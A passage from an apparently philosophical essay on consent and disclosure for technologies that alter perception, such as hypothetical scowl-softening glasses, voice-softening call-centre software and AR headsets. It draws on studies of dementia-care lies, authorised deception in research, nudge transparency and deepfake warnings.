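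Sophie Gibert (2023) argues that manipulation is not wrong in itself, and that when it is wrong, it is because it infringes some other right. If the brother secretly replaced the lenses in his sister's own glasses, he interfered with her property, but it is less obvious which right he infringed if he gave her the glasses as a present. Gibert's critics ask whether there is such a right in every wrongful case, and whether there are independent grounds for believing in it. One could propose a right against secret tampering with one's evidence, but that seems to restate the original complaint about manipulation.

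Patricia Greenspan suggests that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of a relationship. This fits the woman's case, since she would probably feel more betrayed by her brother than by a stranger who did the same thing. The idea is also useful for thinking about places where deception is routine, such as dementia wards, where patients and staff may not agree on what their relationship is.

### Comforting falsehoods in dementia care

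A woman with dementia asks where her husband is. He died years ago, and if staff tell her so, she may grieve as if for the first time, forget, and ask again. In *Care That Matters*, a study of nursing-home staff, a carer answers such a question by saying the husband is at the cottage with their son. Staff in the study also hid medicine in yogurt. Some felt forced to keep up falsehoods that relatives had started.

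Deceiving people for their own good is common in care work. *Fake bus stops for persons with dementia?* (Lorey, 2019) cites research in which more than 90 percent of carers said they occasionally lied to the people they looked after. Most of the Brazilian speech and language therapists surveyed in *Therapeutic lying* had also lied to patients, for reasons that included calming them and stopping them from leaving the building.

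Some homes alter the surroundings instead of saying anything untrue. Lorey describes German nursing homes that have put up fake bus stops in corridors and gardens, some with real signs and timetables. Residents who feel an urge to leave can sit there and wait for a bus that never comes, while staff keep an eye on them. Other homes disguise their exits. Both measures alter what residents perceive without any electronics, by adding a bus stop to the scene or hiding a door.

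The alternatives to a sham bus stop can be worse. Residents who wander off may get lost or walk into traffic, and homes often give agitated residents antipsychotic drugs, which can cause sedation and raise the risk of infection and death. But Lorey notes that the bus stop may add to residents' confusion, and that visitors may pity or mock anyone sitting there. Residents who see through the deception may stop trusting their carers. Practitioners report that the bus stops reduce restlessness, but Lorey found no studies of their benefits and risks.

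The evidence about spoken lies is somewhat better. For *An ethnographic study to develop a taxonomy of lies*, Murray, Thompson and colleagues (2024) watched staff on two hospital wards in north-east England for 338 hours and recorded 250 lies by 63 people. They counted anything short of the whole truth, including jokes that both sides understood, so the total overstates how often staff deceived anyone. One patient who kept asking for their mother settled when told she was at home and fine. A man who had thrown a table while demanding his money grew calmer when a healthcare assistant brought him fake banknotes. But another patient spat out her tablets after an irritated nurse told her that her daughter had rung to say she must take them.

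Murray and colleagues conclude that a lie's effect depended more on why and how staff told it than on its content. Kind staff who were trying to meet the patient's needs got good results, and the one clearly bad reaction lasted less than a minute. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the lies were necessary. If the good results came mostly from the staff's warmth, a warm and truthful answer might sometimes have worked as well, but the study didn't compare the two. Lorey also cites evidence that training and supporting staff can reduce the use of antipsychotic drugs without worsening residents' symptoms.

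Professional guidance tends to permit such lies reluctantly. The Mental Health Foundation, a British charity, recommended in 2016 that carers start as close to the whole truth as possible, and move towards an untruth only if the truth causes unnecessary distress. Between the two, carers can look for the meaning behind a question, distract the person, or go along with what they believe. Murray and colleagues note that lying may still breach carers' professional codes. Lorey argues that the Declaration of Geneva, a pledge for physicians, supports putting wellbeing ahead of autonomy because it mentions wellbeing first, but the order of two sentences is weak evidence for that priority.

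*To Lie or Not to Lie* (Casey, Lynch and colleagues, 2020) reports on focus groups with 14 people with memory problems and 18 carers. Everyone rejected deliberate lying with the intention to deceive, but they accepted a "good lie" or "white lie" in certain circumstances. These answers are hard to reconcile, since most comforting lies only work if the person believes them. Participants may have been thinking about the motive for the lie.

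### What carries over to competent adults

The brother might argue that if building a sham bus stop is acceptable, redrawing a scowl must be too. But most of these falsehoods sustain or create false beliefs for the sake of comfort and safety, rather than correct them, so they aren't epistemic paternalism. They support him only if he is willing to defend his glasses as a way of making his sister feel better, whether or not what she believes is true.

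The stronger justification for lying to someone with severe dementia is that the truth hurts and does no lasting good. A competent adult can remember an explanation and act on it, and she can also remember being deceived. Murray and colleagues' patients often forgot an exchange within minutes, but a woman who discovered what her glasses did could distrust her brother and her own eyes for years.

Being wrong about strangers doesn't make someone incompetent. Croce observes that the boundary is blurry, since Jerry can't see his own bias and so may be unable to judge how best to correct it. But nearly everyone has biases they can't see, including the people who design the glasses. If that were enough to lose the right to be asked, hardly anyone would keep it. Severe anxiety may impair someone's judgement more seriously, though a frightened person can usually still say whether she wants help and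 what kind. Many people with early dementia can too, and they may be able to consent in advance to being deceived later.

Lorey's precautions for using sham bus stops apply to the glasses better than the permission itself does. Lorey would allow the stops only as a last resort and only for the residents' benefit, never to save staff time. Carers would have to watch how each resident reacts and give up the sham at the first sign of harm. The brother could follow the same rules, but he would have to notice for himself when the glasses were hurting his sister, because she wouldn't know they were the cause and so couldn't tell him.

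## What valid consent requires

Suppose the brother in the scowl case asks his sister whether she would like glasses that soften scowls, and she says yes. Consent can make an otherwise wrong act permissible, as when someone invites a visitor into their home, but only if the consent is valid. An alteration can undermine that validity even if the brother is honest and his sister is keen.

He still needs to ask his sister, even if he thinks she would agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes how doctors use presumed consent, the argument that someone would agree if asked, to treat unconscious patients whose wishes they can't discover in time. That argument doesn't apply to his sister, because she is awake and he can ask her.

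### Five conditions

Consent must come from someone who can make the decision, and frightened adults usually can. But in a hostile-looking crowd, the woman might agree to anything that would stop the scowls, so her brother should ask her at home.

She also needs information. There are three legal standards for what doctors must tell a patient: what doctors customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would want to know, or what this particular patient would want to know. The first doesn't help here because no profession has customs about scowl glasses. The second could leave out what this woman needs to know, because a reasonable wearer might not care about the one face that matters to her, such as her landlord's. The third seems to suit the glasses best, though somebody has to find out what matters to her.

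Philosophers disagree about how much she must understand. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can be valid even if the person giving it doesn't understand everything the other party ought to disclose. That seems reasonable, since few users would follow the arithmetic of the scowl case. She would presumably still need to understand that the glasses hide hostile scowls as well as harmless ones. She can't know in advance what it is like to spend months among neutral faces, but some philosophers think a person can validly agree to such an experience if she realises how little she knows about it.

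Her agreement must be voluntary, which it wouldn't be if her brother threatened to throw her out of his house unless she wore the glasses.

Consent has a limited scope. In an example from *The Scope of Consent*, a woman who lets one person into her home hasn't given anyone else permission to enter, or given her visitor permission to kiss her. Similarly, a wearer who agrees to glasses that soften strangers' scowls hasn't agreed to let them soften her husband's, or to let the manufacturer make advertisements more eye-catching. Software can easily exceed the scope of consent by accident. For example, an update might change which expressions the glasses treat as scowls, and she would have no way to see the difference.

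Finally, the user must be free to withdraw. She can take off her glasses at any time, just as research participants can leave a study, and she doesn't need a good reason. Doctors may not operate on a competent patient who refuses safe and useful surgery because of a simple misunderstanding, even though a similar misunderstanding could make a patient's consent invalid.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, consent has to be more thorough when an intervention is riskier, has more impact or involves more controversial values, and when the person in charge has conflicting interests and little supervision. Noise-cancelling headphones don't require a signed form, but glasses that change the wearer's view of other people for months require much more thorough consent, particularly if the manufacturer profits from every hour of use.

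### Mistakes about what one has agreed to

People sometimes agree to something because of a false belief. Dougherty's *Deception and Consent* describes the case of Ana Margarita Martinez, whose husband vanished from their Florida home and then appeared on television in Havana as a Cuban spy. She sued the Cuban government, partly on the grounds that she hadn't validly consented to sex with him, and won millions of dollars when Cuba didn't contest the case. Not every false belief can invalidate consent, because then almost nobody would ever have validly consented to anything. One proposal is to ask how reliably knowing the hidden fact would have led the person to refuse.

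Dougherty distinguishes two explanations of why deception invalidates consent. On a duty-first account, the consent is invalid because the person seeking it breached certain duties, such as the duty not to deceive. On an awareness-first account, it is invalid because the person giving it didn't know what they needed to know.

These accounts can lead to different conclusions when software has learned to redraw scowls and nobody at the company has noticed. The company hasn't lied to its customers, so their consent may be valid on a duty-first account, unless the company had a duty to investigate. On an awareness-first account, their consent is invalid if they needed to know about the redrawn faces. The awareness-first answer seems better here, because otherwise a company could get valid consent more easily by not testing its product. It means that an innocent mistake can invalidate consent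 just as a lie can, though the company would be less to blame.

### Agreeing not to notice

The scowl glasses correct a rational user's belief only if she doesn't know what they do, and the better she understands them, the less they can correct it. An honest conversation about what she is agreeing to could therefore defeat their purpose.

Redirected walking and SoftVoice don't have this problem, since both can work on people who know about them. Neutral faces might still soothe a woman who knows some are false.

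Her specific consent would authorise exactly the change her brother has described. That may be enough if she mainly wants comfort. If she wants a more accurate view of strangers, her consent is still valid, but the change may not give her that view. The glasses couldn't ask her permission for each face, because asking would reveal the scowl.

She could instead agree to a general policy of alteration without knowing when the glasses apply it. That uncertainty alone doesn't make her beliefs more accurate. Suppose she knew that the glasses softened half of all scowls, chosen at random. On the earlier figures, she would put the chance that a stranger is hostile at about 0.38 on average, which is further from the true rate of 0.10 than the 0.33 she reaches by seeing real faces.

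A policy that gives her information does better. Suppose the software could distinguish hostile scowls from harmless ones and redrew only the harmless ones. If she knew this, she would be certain that anyone she saw scowling was hostile, and would estimate a 0.12 chance of hostility for everyone else. Her average belief would be 0.19, nearly as low as the 0.16 she reaches with the secret glasses, and she would be much better at recognising hostile strangers. The example relies on the strong assumption that the software never misclassifies a scowl, but it shows that the difficulty with consent arises only when an alteration corrects a belief by making the person misread the evidence.

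### Agreeing to a goal

Some people would rather agree to a goal and leave the method to the software. *ShadAR* (Mei, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) describes a headset prototype that works this way. Users say what they want, an AI model writes code to alter their view, and the change appears in about 30 to 45 seconds.

The team invited 21 researchers in human-computer interaction to a 90-minute workshop to try the system and suggest uses. Some requests specified a change, such as pixelating everything except a screen, but others specified only a result. When one group asked it to make them laugh, the system added googly eyes and distorted a face. Two groups asked to feel as if they were on an LSD trip, and one got neon haloes while the other got kaleidoscopic double vision.

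Someone who asks for a laugh has authorised a harmless surprise. If a woman asks to feel less afraid of strangers, it is less clear what she has authorised. She might expect directions to a quieter street and be appalled to learn that the software had shown her false faces instead.

Bioethicists usually disapprove of patients giving doctors such blanket consent, though there are exceptions. Since 2018, American regulations have let people who donate blood in a medical trial authorise its use in future research without approving each study. But that research doesn't change how donors see other people. Mei and colleagues suggest that the software could ask users what they mean or offer them several options. This would make consent more specific, but it wouldn't help if the chosen option worked only when the user didn't know about it.

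### Agreeing to be deceived

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they study placebos. In the balanced placebo design, researchers tell some participants that they will get a drug and others that they will get a placebo, and only half of each group gets what they were told. This separates the effect of the drug from the effect of expecting it, but the researchers have to lie to half the participants.

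*Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* (Miller, Wendler and Swartzman, 2005) recommends "authorised deception". The consent form states that the researchers have deliberately misdescribed parts of the study and will explain the deception at the end. It also states that an independent ethics committee has checked that the form describes the main risks and benefits accurately. Participants therefore agree to be deceived about something unspecified, but not about any major risk.

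Warning participants that they might be deceived may not spoil the results. Miller and colleagues describe an experiment by Holmes and Bennett in which psychology students expected painful electric shocks that never came. Students who had heard that psychologists occasionally deceive people were just as anxious as the rest, and their pulse and breathing were no different. Wiener and Erker gave 68 students either true or false information about the verdict in a rape trial, after warning half of them that they might be misinformed. The warning did not change how the students assigned responsibility. But Miller and colleagues caution that psychology students may expect deception anyway.

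A woman wearing scowl glasses would also have months to work out what they were doing. *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* raises the objection that participants warned of deception would try to guess which details were false, and that the warning could make them anxious. This is a particular concern for someone already afraid of strangers, because a warning that some of what she sees will be false might make her suspicious of every friendly face.

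Um (2024), in *Honesty in Human Subject Research*, thinks authorised deception is promising but such general consent is too vague. One improvement is to list the possibilities without revealing which is real, for example by telling participants that a pill is either a drug or sugar. The brother could similarly tell his sister that the glasses either soften every scowl or do nothing. This works for pills that look alike, but she would soon work out which glasses she had. A single scowl would show that they did nothing, and a long run of neutral faces would suggest that they softened every scowl.

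Um also suggests specifying the subject of the deception but not its content. Poker players accept that others will bluff about their cards, but not that someone will hide an extra card up a sleeve. The woman could agree to let the glasses mislead her only about strangers' faces. That would rule out hidden advertisements and altered road signs, but the glasses could still deceive her about hostile strangers, where deception could hurt her most.

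Explaining a deception afterwards doesn't fully make up for it. Um compares deceiving someone to taking their money, which is borrowing if they agree beforehand and stealing if they don't. The owner may forgive the theft, but can no longer refuse it. For the same reason, it isn't enough to predict that most people wouldn't mind being deceived, because anyone who would have minded was entitled to refuse.

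The relationship between the deceiver and the deceived also matters. Miller and colleagues discuss a study in which 13 women with irritable bowel syndrome received painful treatment and false information about the drugs from their regular doctor. They think authorised deception is harder to defend in such a case because patients rely on their own doctor to tell them the truth. The woman's brother is more like that doctor than a researcher she has just met, so if she wants to try deceptive glasses, it might be better for someone else to run the arrangement.

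### Consent that binds a later self

People can also make decisions for their future selves. Some patients ask their doctor to lie to them if the prognosis turns out to be hopeless. The woman could ask her brother to turn on the glasses at a time of his choosing and not tell her. In one version, she authorises him to stay silent but not to lie, so if she asks, he tells her everything. This is fairly easy to accept, because she can end the arrangement by asking.

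In a stricter version, she also tells him to deny everything if she asks. When she asks six months later, he has to choose between her earlier wish and her present one. Advance directives usually apply when a patient can no longer decide, but she still can. She has changed her mind, or at least become curious, and it is hard to see why her earlier decision should take precedence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people may be unable to give up some rights even voluntarily, such as the right to leave a clinical trial. The right to stop others from altering what one sees seems a good candidate. There may be reasonable exceptions for short periods. Someone who pays for a frightening virtual-reality game might ask the staff to ignore his pleas to stop for ten minutes, but he would still want a safe word that ended the game.

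The woman might also forget the arrangement. The glasses could then work as well as if her brother had never told her, even though she had agreed to them. But she can't withdraw from something she doesn't remember, so her consent would no longer give her any control.

### Why withdrawal can fail

Someone who remembers agreeing to wear glasses that hide scowls may still lack the facts that would make her stop. She might take them off for good if she knew that a hostile man regularly waited outside her building, but she wouldn't see his scowl while wearing them.

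People can also misidentify what has influenced them. Guerouaou, Vaiva and Aucouturier (2021), in *The shallow of your smile*, cite an experiment in which researchers used software to alter the voices of mock patients calling an emergency line. Doctors responded more urgently when the software made a caller sound more dominant, but they attributed their response to the medical situation rather than the voice, so they would have had no reason to complain about the software.

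The glasses may also change the attitudes the woman uses to judge them. After six months she might say she loves them, because she no longer feels afraid. Her approval still counts for something, since people who recover from depression are often glad they were treated, and few people think they should distrust that feeling. But a company could train glasses to make people like wearing them, and a low return rate would then be poor evidence of consent.

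One remedy is for permission to expire, after a month for example, unless the woman renews it. She would then no longer need a reason to withdraw it. This would help people who have forgotten about the glasses or can't be bothered to change a setting, but not someone who renews happily because the glasses have hidden every reason to refuse.

She could spend a week without alterations before deciding whether to renew, so that she sees real faces and can compare the two experiences. But the week might also mislead her. If she has become used to neutral faces, the first few scowls could alarm her so much that she puts the glasses back on, even if she would have been fine after another fortnight. Having someone to talk to during that week would help, as would trying more than one week before relying on the result.

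An independent reviewer could check what the glasses hid from her by comparing a sample of real and displayed faces, and could end the arrangement if the glasses hid a threat. This resembles the independent committee's role in authorised deception, but the review would have to continue for as long as she wore the glasses. The reviewer might not know what the wearer would object to, so she could list her deal-breakers in advance, such as altering the face of anyone she has reported to the police. A reviewer paid by the manufacturer would have a reason to overlook problems.

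### Consent at work

SoftVoice raises fewer doubts about whether workers are informed and can withdraw consent, because they can still hear the caller's words and some of the anger. It is harder to establish whether they agree to it freely, since their employer buys the service.

Most philosophers define coercion roughly as threatening to make someone seriously worse off than they are or should be unless they consent. An employer who fires people for turning off SoftVoice would probably meet this definition. It may be more common for workers to agree because they worry that refusing would hurt their next appraisal. A similar problem arises in medicine when a doctor asks a patient to join the doctor's own study. Many people consider the patient's consent involuntary even if the doctor has made no threat, because the patient depends on the doctor and can't be sure that refusing is safe.

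Workers may also have no good alternative. If the choice is between softened and unsoftened abuse, nearly everyone will choose the softened version. This alone doesn't make their consent invalid, since a sick person can validly agree to take an unpleasant drug that is the only way to survive. But in the workers' case, the employer decides what the other options are. If a call centre introduces SoftVoice and then stops workers from hanging up on abusive callers, it has made the software hard to refuse. Workers could choose more freely if they could hang up or pass the call to a manager whether or not they used SoftVoice.

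The existence of such software can create pressure to use it. Guerouaou and colleagues suggest that once people can control an emotional expression with a device, others may blame them for not doing so. A manager might tell a distressed worker they should have kept SoftVoice on. The pressure could be worse when software changes workers' own voices. CNRS News' *The unforeseen acceptance of deepfakes* warns that companies could use it to neutralise the foreign accents of customer service staff, which might increase discrimination.

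Requiring a signed form for every call would be excessive. A private switch that managers can't monitor would probably help workers more than a long agreement on their first day.

### What people find acceptable

Guerouaou and colleagues asked 303 people to judge imagined uses of a device that changes the emotion in a voice in real time. Participants believed that a French start-up was considering selling it. They read 12 short scenarios and rated how morally acceptable each was, from 1 (totally unacceptable) to 9 (totally acceptable). In one, call centre operators used the device to make angry customers less tiring to listen to. *The Ethics of expressive vocal deep-fakes*, a set of slides by Guerouaou and Aucouturier, describes another, in which the device made a depressed patient's voice sound more smiling to the patient's relatives.

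For each scenario, participants also judged whether users could hide the device from the people they talked to, and whether the doctor or coach who recommended it could hide the alteration from the user. The researchers told participants that secrecy would make the device more effective.

| Use of the device | Average rating, from 1 to 9 |
|---|---|
| Open use, all scenarios | 6.49 |
| Open use, for therapy | 6.7 |
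| Open use, to enhance ability | 6.2 |
| Open use, to reduce anxiety | 6.8 |
| Open use, to reduce anger | 6.5 |
| Open use, to make a voice more smiling | 6.3 |
| Hidden from the people the user talks to | 6.08 |
| Hidden from the user | 3.3 |

Participants' acceptability ratings depended much more on whether the user knew about the alteration than on whether it was for therapy. The ratings were similar whether participants imagined themselves or somebody else as the user. Participants found it somewhat less acceptable to change what users heard than to change how users sounded to others. The researchers' summary in CNRS News mentions only users who don't know the device is changing their own voice, but the low rating also covers users who unknowingly hear altered voices.

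The low rating for secrecy supports asking people before altering what they hear. It doesn't show how participants would judge secrecy that someone had agreed to in advance, because no question covered that. The imagined device also had parts worn in the ear and at the throat, disguised as jewellery. Guerouaou and colleagues suggest that participants may have objected to secretly fitting someone with a physical device, and might mind a hidden software filter less.

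All the participants lived in France, most were university students, and their average age was about 26, so results could differ among older people or in other countries. Participants who liked science fiction tended to be more accepting. One of the researchers advises Alta Voce, a start-up that develops voice transformation. A high average rating also doesn't show that a practice is right, especially for the minority who object to it.

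### Do bystanders have a say?

A headset user's consent can't cover everyone they look at. At Mei and colleagues' workshop, 17 of the 63 requests targeted people. One group wanted to "blur people I don't like". Another asked to turn the people around them "nude color", for comic effect and to ease social anxiety. The researchers acknowledge that the crowded room may have made people a more obvious target. The participants were also specialists brainstorming future uses, so the figure is weak evidence of how the public would use such a headset.

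Mei and colleagues argue that people should know about visual alterations to their appearance and have the final say over them. They call for "consent architectures" that give both wearers and bystanders control and specify who may make which kinds of alteration in which contexts.

The opposing view is that people have no say over how others perceive them. Nobody needs permission to take off their glasses and blur a crowd, or to imagine a frightening boss in a clown costume. Even in medicine, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a doctor may not need consent to examine a mole on a patient's cheek from across a desk.

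Another example from the workshop supports this view. A participant with red-green colour blindness asked for help telling the colours apart, and the software shifted red objects towards pink. He then noticed another participant's green hoodie, which he had missed before. If everyone had the final say over how they looked to him, he would have needed permission from everyone in the room to see a difference that most of them could already see.

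That seems to rule out a general veto for bystanders, but they may still have some claims. An alteration can affect how the user treats them. In the experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people gave less money to partners with blurred faces. A bystander may also be trying to communicate. A caller who shouts wants the worker to know that the problem is serious, and a stranger may scowl to get someone to stop following him. If software softens these signals, the caller may be misunderstood and the stranger may have to shout. A tactful secretary who passes on an angry complaint in a calm voice does something similar, and few callers would say that the secretary needed their consent, but they know they are speaking through a secretary.

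Some alterations seem wrong even if they don't change how the user behaves. Someone who uses software to make strangers appear naked or to change their skin colour is using their bodies for amusement. Most people would find a realistic image of themselves much more intrusive than a private fantasy, and the user could save or share it. In such cases a bystander's refusal should be decisive, and silence shouldn't count as agreement.

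At the workshop, OpenAI's model refused to write the code for the "nude color" request, so a company's content policy, rather than anyone in the room, protected the bystanders. Mei and colleagues argue that such policies aren't enough because they leave both the wearer and the people in view out of the decision.

Giving each bystander a veto would be difficult in practice. The prototype can detect people but not identify them, so if a user asks it to highlight someone in red and another person walks in, it highlights both. To respect one stranger's refusal, glasses would have to recognise that stranger, and many people who don't want software to alter their face would object even more to registering it in a database. It would be easier to forbid certain alterations for everyone, such as undressing people, and to leave users free to correct colours or blur a crowd. Softening a stranger's scowl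 is harder to classify, because some people would be glad to look friendlier and others mean to look unfriendly.

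## What disclosure can and cannot do

A user can't properly agree to an alteration nobody has told her about. Disclosure means telling her that a system alters what she perceives, what it changes, who chose the change and why. This can help her decide whether to use the system. It can also help her allow for the alteration when she looks at a particular face, but experiments suggest that people often fail to correct for an influence even when they know about it and believe what they have heard about it.

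### What there is to disclose

The manufacturer could tell the woman in the scowl case only that her glasses alter what she sees. She would then have reason to doubt everything, from road signs to her husband's smile. If she also knew that the glasses alter only scowls, she could trust the road signs again. To judge a neutral face, she would also need to know which scowls the glasses soften. A neutral face is somewhat reassuring if they soften only harmless scowls, but uninformative if they soften every scowl.

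Knowing who chose the policy, and why, would help her guess how the glasses behave in situations the manual doesn't mention. She would probably guess differently about glasses from a therapist she had hired than about glasses from a company that earns more the longer she wears them.

Researchers who study nudges have used "transparency" to mean disclosing many different things. Michaelsen (2024) reviews their experiments in *Transparency and nudging* and cites a count of nine. Michaelsen suggests that, to prevent manipulation, people need to know at least that somebody is trying to influence them and towards what. *Notes on the limits of nudge ethics manipulation* sets a stricter condition, that people must be able to work out who designed the nudge, what the designer intended to achieve and how. Even that may not be enough when a system alters perception, because a user who knows why her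 glasses soften scowls still can't see people's real expressions.

A manufacturer can't disclose behavior it doesn't know about. Suppose the software in a pair of smart glasses has learned to redraw scowls because anxious users then wear the glasses longer. If the company hasn't noticed, even an honest company would leave this out of the manual. It could still make the glasses record every change, so that someone could look for the pattern.

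### The general policy and the single face

Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, distinguishes openness about a type of interference from openness about each instance (token) of it. If a government announces that it will fight obesity by splicing subliminal pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme, viewers know the method but can't tell when a picture appears. In a cafeteria that puts healthy food first, customers can see the arrangement by looking along the counter.

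People who know the general policy can decide whether to accept it. They can vote against the government or not buy the glasses. But they need to identify individual alterations to correct for them, or to catch someone going beyond what people agreed to. Bovens worries that a government with permission to show carrots could slip in advertisements for itself before an election. Similarly, a manufacturer with permission to soften scowls could make the staff in its own shops look friendlier.

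Knowing that a fake is present may do little to help people identify it. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* reports an experiment in which participants watched five videos after a warning that at least one was a deepfake, a realistic fake made with AI. Only 21.6 percent selected only the one fake. Nearly half selected more than one video, so the warning may mainly have made participants suspicious.

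Because nudges "work best in the dark", Bovens doesn't require a sign beside each one, only that a watchful person be able to spot it and complain about it. Scowl glasses arguably meet this standard, since the woman can lift them and look. But a worker using SoftVoice hears only the softened voice, and people in Fane's shared meeting view can't look behind the painted desk. Experts with special equipment could check these systems, but Bovens thinks people should also be able to find out for themselves. By that standard, both systems need to mark each alteration or give users a way to get the original back.

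Marking every altered face would reveal most of what the glasses had hidden from the woman. If a small ring appeared around each softened scowl, she would learn as much from the ring as from the scowl, and the glasses would no longer correct her view of strangers. She might still want them, since a ring is probably less frightening than a scowl. Similarly, a light on a call-centre worker's screen could show that the caller is angry while SoftVoice keeps the voice easy to listen to.

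### Notices, marks, logs and switches

The main practical forms of disclosure differ in when they reach the user and in how much she has to do.

| Form | What the user can do with it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notice at set-up | Refuse the alteration or choose a different policy | She may forget it, and it doesn't identify altered faces |
| Mark in view | Discount or check a face while the person is still there | It takes attention all day |
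| Log | Find patterns, correct a memory or show a reviewer what happened | It comes too late for decisions on the street |
| Switch to the unaltered input | See or hear the original | She has to suspect something first |

The log is the only one that would help if the police asked her about a man who later attacked someone. She could check whether he had been scowling when she passed him. But the log would then have to store pictures of strangers, many of whom would object. It also shouldn't replace telling her in advance. In some of the experiments Michaelsen reviews, people who learned about a nudge only afterwards thought worse of whoever had designed it.

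The biggest drawback of marks is the attention they require. On the earlier figures, 35 of every 100 strangers scowl, so the woman would see 35 rings on a short walk through a crowd of 100. In the experiments reported in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), the warning appeared alone on the screen for at least five seconds before the video. Giving each ring that much attention would take almost three minutes, and by then the strangers would be gone. Spearing and colleagues point out that real warnings are often subtle and people may not notice them, so laboratory results may overstate how well warnings work.

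### The Self++ design

*Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026) combines several of these forms in a blueprint for headsets and glasses that mix real and virtual scenes. The blueprint has three principles. Transparency means users know what the system is hiding or changing, and why. Adaptivity means help changes as the user's abilities do, so highlights that teach someone to notice a pattern should fade once they can find it alone. Negotiability means users can inspect, override and reverse any change, for instance with a "show me what was removed" control.

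Piumsomboon discusses a prototype called Ad-Blocked Reality, which covers billboards. It reportedly left people calmer and more focused, but raised the concern that it might hide something they needed to know. With a control for uncovering billboards, a user could check whether one announced a road closure.

Scowl glasses built on these principles would come with an explanation of what they soften and a way to see any face unaltered. They would also let more scowls through as the woman grew less afraid, much as therapists sometimes increase a patient's exposure to what frightens them. This makes transparency harder, because she can't judge a neutral face without knowing what the glasses currently soften, and a setting that changes every week is hard to keep track of. She could approve each change herself, so that she would at least know when it happened.

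To avoid demanding too much attention, Piumsomboon draws on an earlier framework for explaining AI decisions in augmented reality. Explanations are always available, but normally appear only when the user asks. They appear automatically only in special cases, such as when the user seems surprised or the software is uncertain, and only if the user has attention to spare. This makes sense for an unexpected arrow on a corridor wall, but it works badly for scowl glasses, because a neutral face surprises nobody, and the more convincing an alteration is, the less likely a user is to ask about it. The glasses could instead prompt the user to check a few faces at random each day.

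Piumsomboon argues that the three principles together protect people from manipulation: transparency prevents trickery, negotiability prevents pressure, and adaptivity keeps the system from doing the user's thinking. The claim about transparency assumes that people who know how a system is influencing them won't form faulty beliefs because of that influence. *Self++* is a blueprint, so evidence on this assumption has to come from other work.

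### Announcing a nudge

*Warning* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) tested whether a default still works on people who know about it. Participants filled in a hypothetical advance directive, a document that sets out which treatments a person wants if they become too ill to say. Some received a form with boxes already ticked in favour of comfort, and others received one with boxes ticked in favour of prolonging life. The researchers told some participants about the defaults before they filled in the form, and told others afterwards and let them revise their answers. The defaults still influenced people's choices.

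According to Hagmann (2014), in a talk also called *Warning*, participants learned that another group had the opposite boxes ticked, so the ticks carried no information about which choice was better. This counts against the innocent explanation that people took the ticked boxes as expert advice. The result is striking for such a serious subject, though nobody's actual treatment depended on the choices.

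Most later experiments had similar results. Among those on defaults with real consequences, Michaelsen found only one in which disclosure weakened the default. In that experiment, the share of participants who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity fell from 62 to 50 percent. In several, at least one wording of the disclosure made people more likely to go along with the default. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 results from 23 publications. According to a summary by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, transparency on average made nudges more effective at changing behaviour.

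That doesn't prove people are helpless against nudges they know about, because many participants may not have known about the nudge. In several studies that Michaelsen cites, about half of the participants or fewer could correctly answer simple multiple-choice questions about the disclosure. In another pair of studies, about a third of participants noticed that someone had preselected an option, and pointing this out raised the figure only to almost 60 percent.

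A disclosure can also put pressure on people. In many of these experiments, the default was to answer extra survey questions without pay, and the participants relied on the researchers to approve their work. When participants learned that the researchers had preselected "yes", they may have taken it as an instruction. In one experiment, the disclosure had a slightly larger effect than the default itself.

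Agreeing with a nudge is also a good reason to go along with it. A form with a preselected answer still shows every option, so someone who knows about the default and likes that answer has no reason to change it. But a user who sees altered faces can't compare the neutral expression with the one it replaced.

### Labels on AI-written messages

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler disclosure. The researchers asked 1,601 Americans how strongly they supported one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and then showed them a message in favour of it. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected any factual errors. Some participants saw a label naming an expert AI model as the author, some saw one naming a human policy expert, and some saw no label.

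Support rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. More than nine in ten participants who saw a label believed it, but the label did not significantly affect how much they changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they would share it. The difference between the AI label and no label was about a tenth of a point. The researchers had planned the experiment to detect a difference of 3 points, so they could have missed a small effect. There was also some sign that older people responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

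This is less worrying than it first appears, because the label didn't suggest that the message was wrong. A sound argument for paying student athletes is just as sound coming from a machine, and readers who knew a machine wrote it could still assess the reasons. Labelling a scowl as softened by software would be much more damaging, since it would mean that the expression the user sees is false.

A label's content may matter as much as its presence. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) compared labels that described how a post was made with labels that warned it might mislead. Both kinds reduced belief in the post. Glasses could similarly label a face "altered" or "may be hostile". The second label would be more useful to a woman walking home alone, but it might bring back the fear that the glasses were meant to relieve.

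### Warnings that a video is fake

Deepfake warnings are a closer test, because viewers learn that what they see and hear never happened. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, participants watched a minute of apparently secret footage in which a fictional local official, John Carter, admitted taking a bribe. They then rated whether he was guilty of a crime from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), with 0 labelled "impossible to say".

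The second experiment used a deepfake and a real recording of an actor with the same script. Some participants saw a generic warning that deepfakes exist, some saw a specific warning that the video had been flagged as one, and some saw neither.

| Warning | Guilt rating after the fake video | Judged him guilty because of the fake video | Guilt rating after the real video | Judged him guilty because of the real video |
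|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 86.5% | 2.18 | 89.7% |
| Generic | 0.73 | 62.5% | 1.49 | 82.1% |
| Specific | 0.62 | 47.1% | 1.29 | 65.8% |

A control group watched a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession. The group's average rating was −0.29, and 10.4 percent of its members judged Carter guilty because of the video. The specific warning therefore removed much, but not all, of the fake confession's influence.

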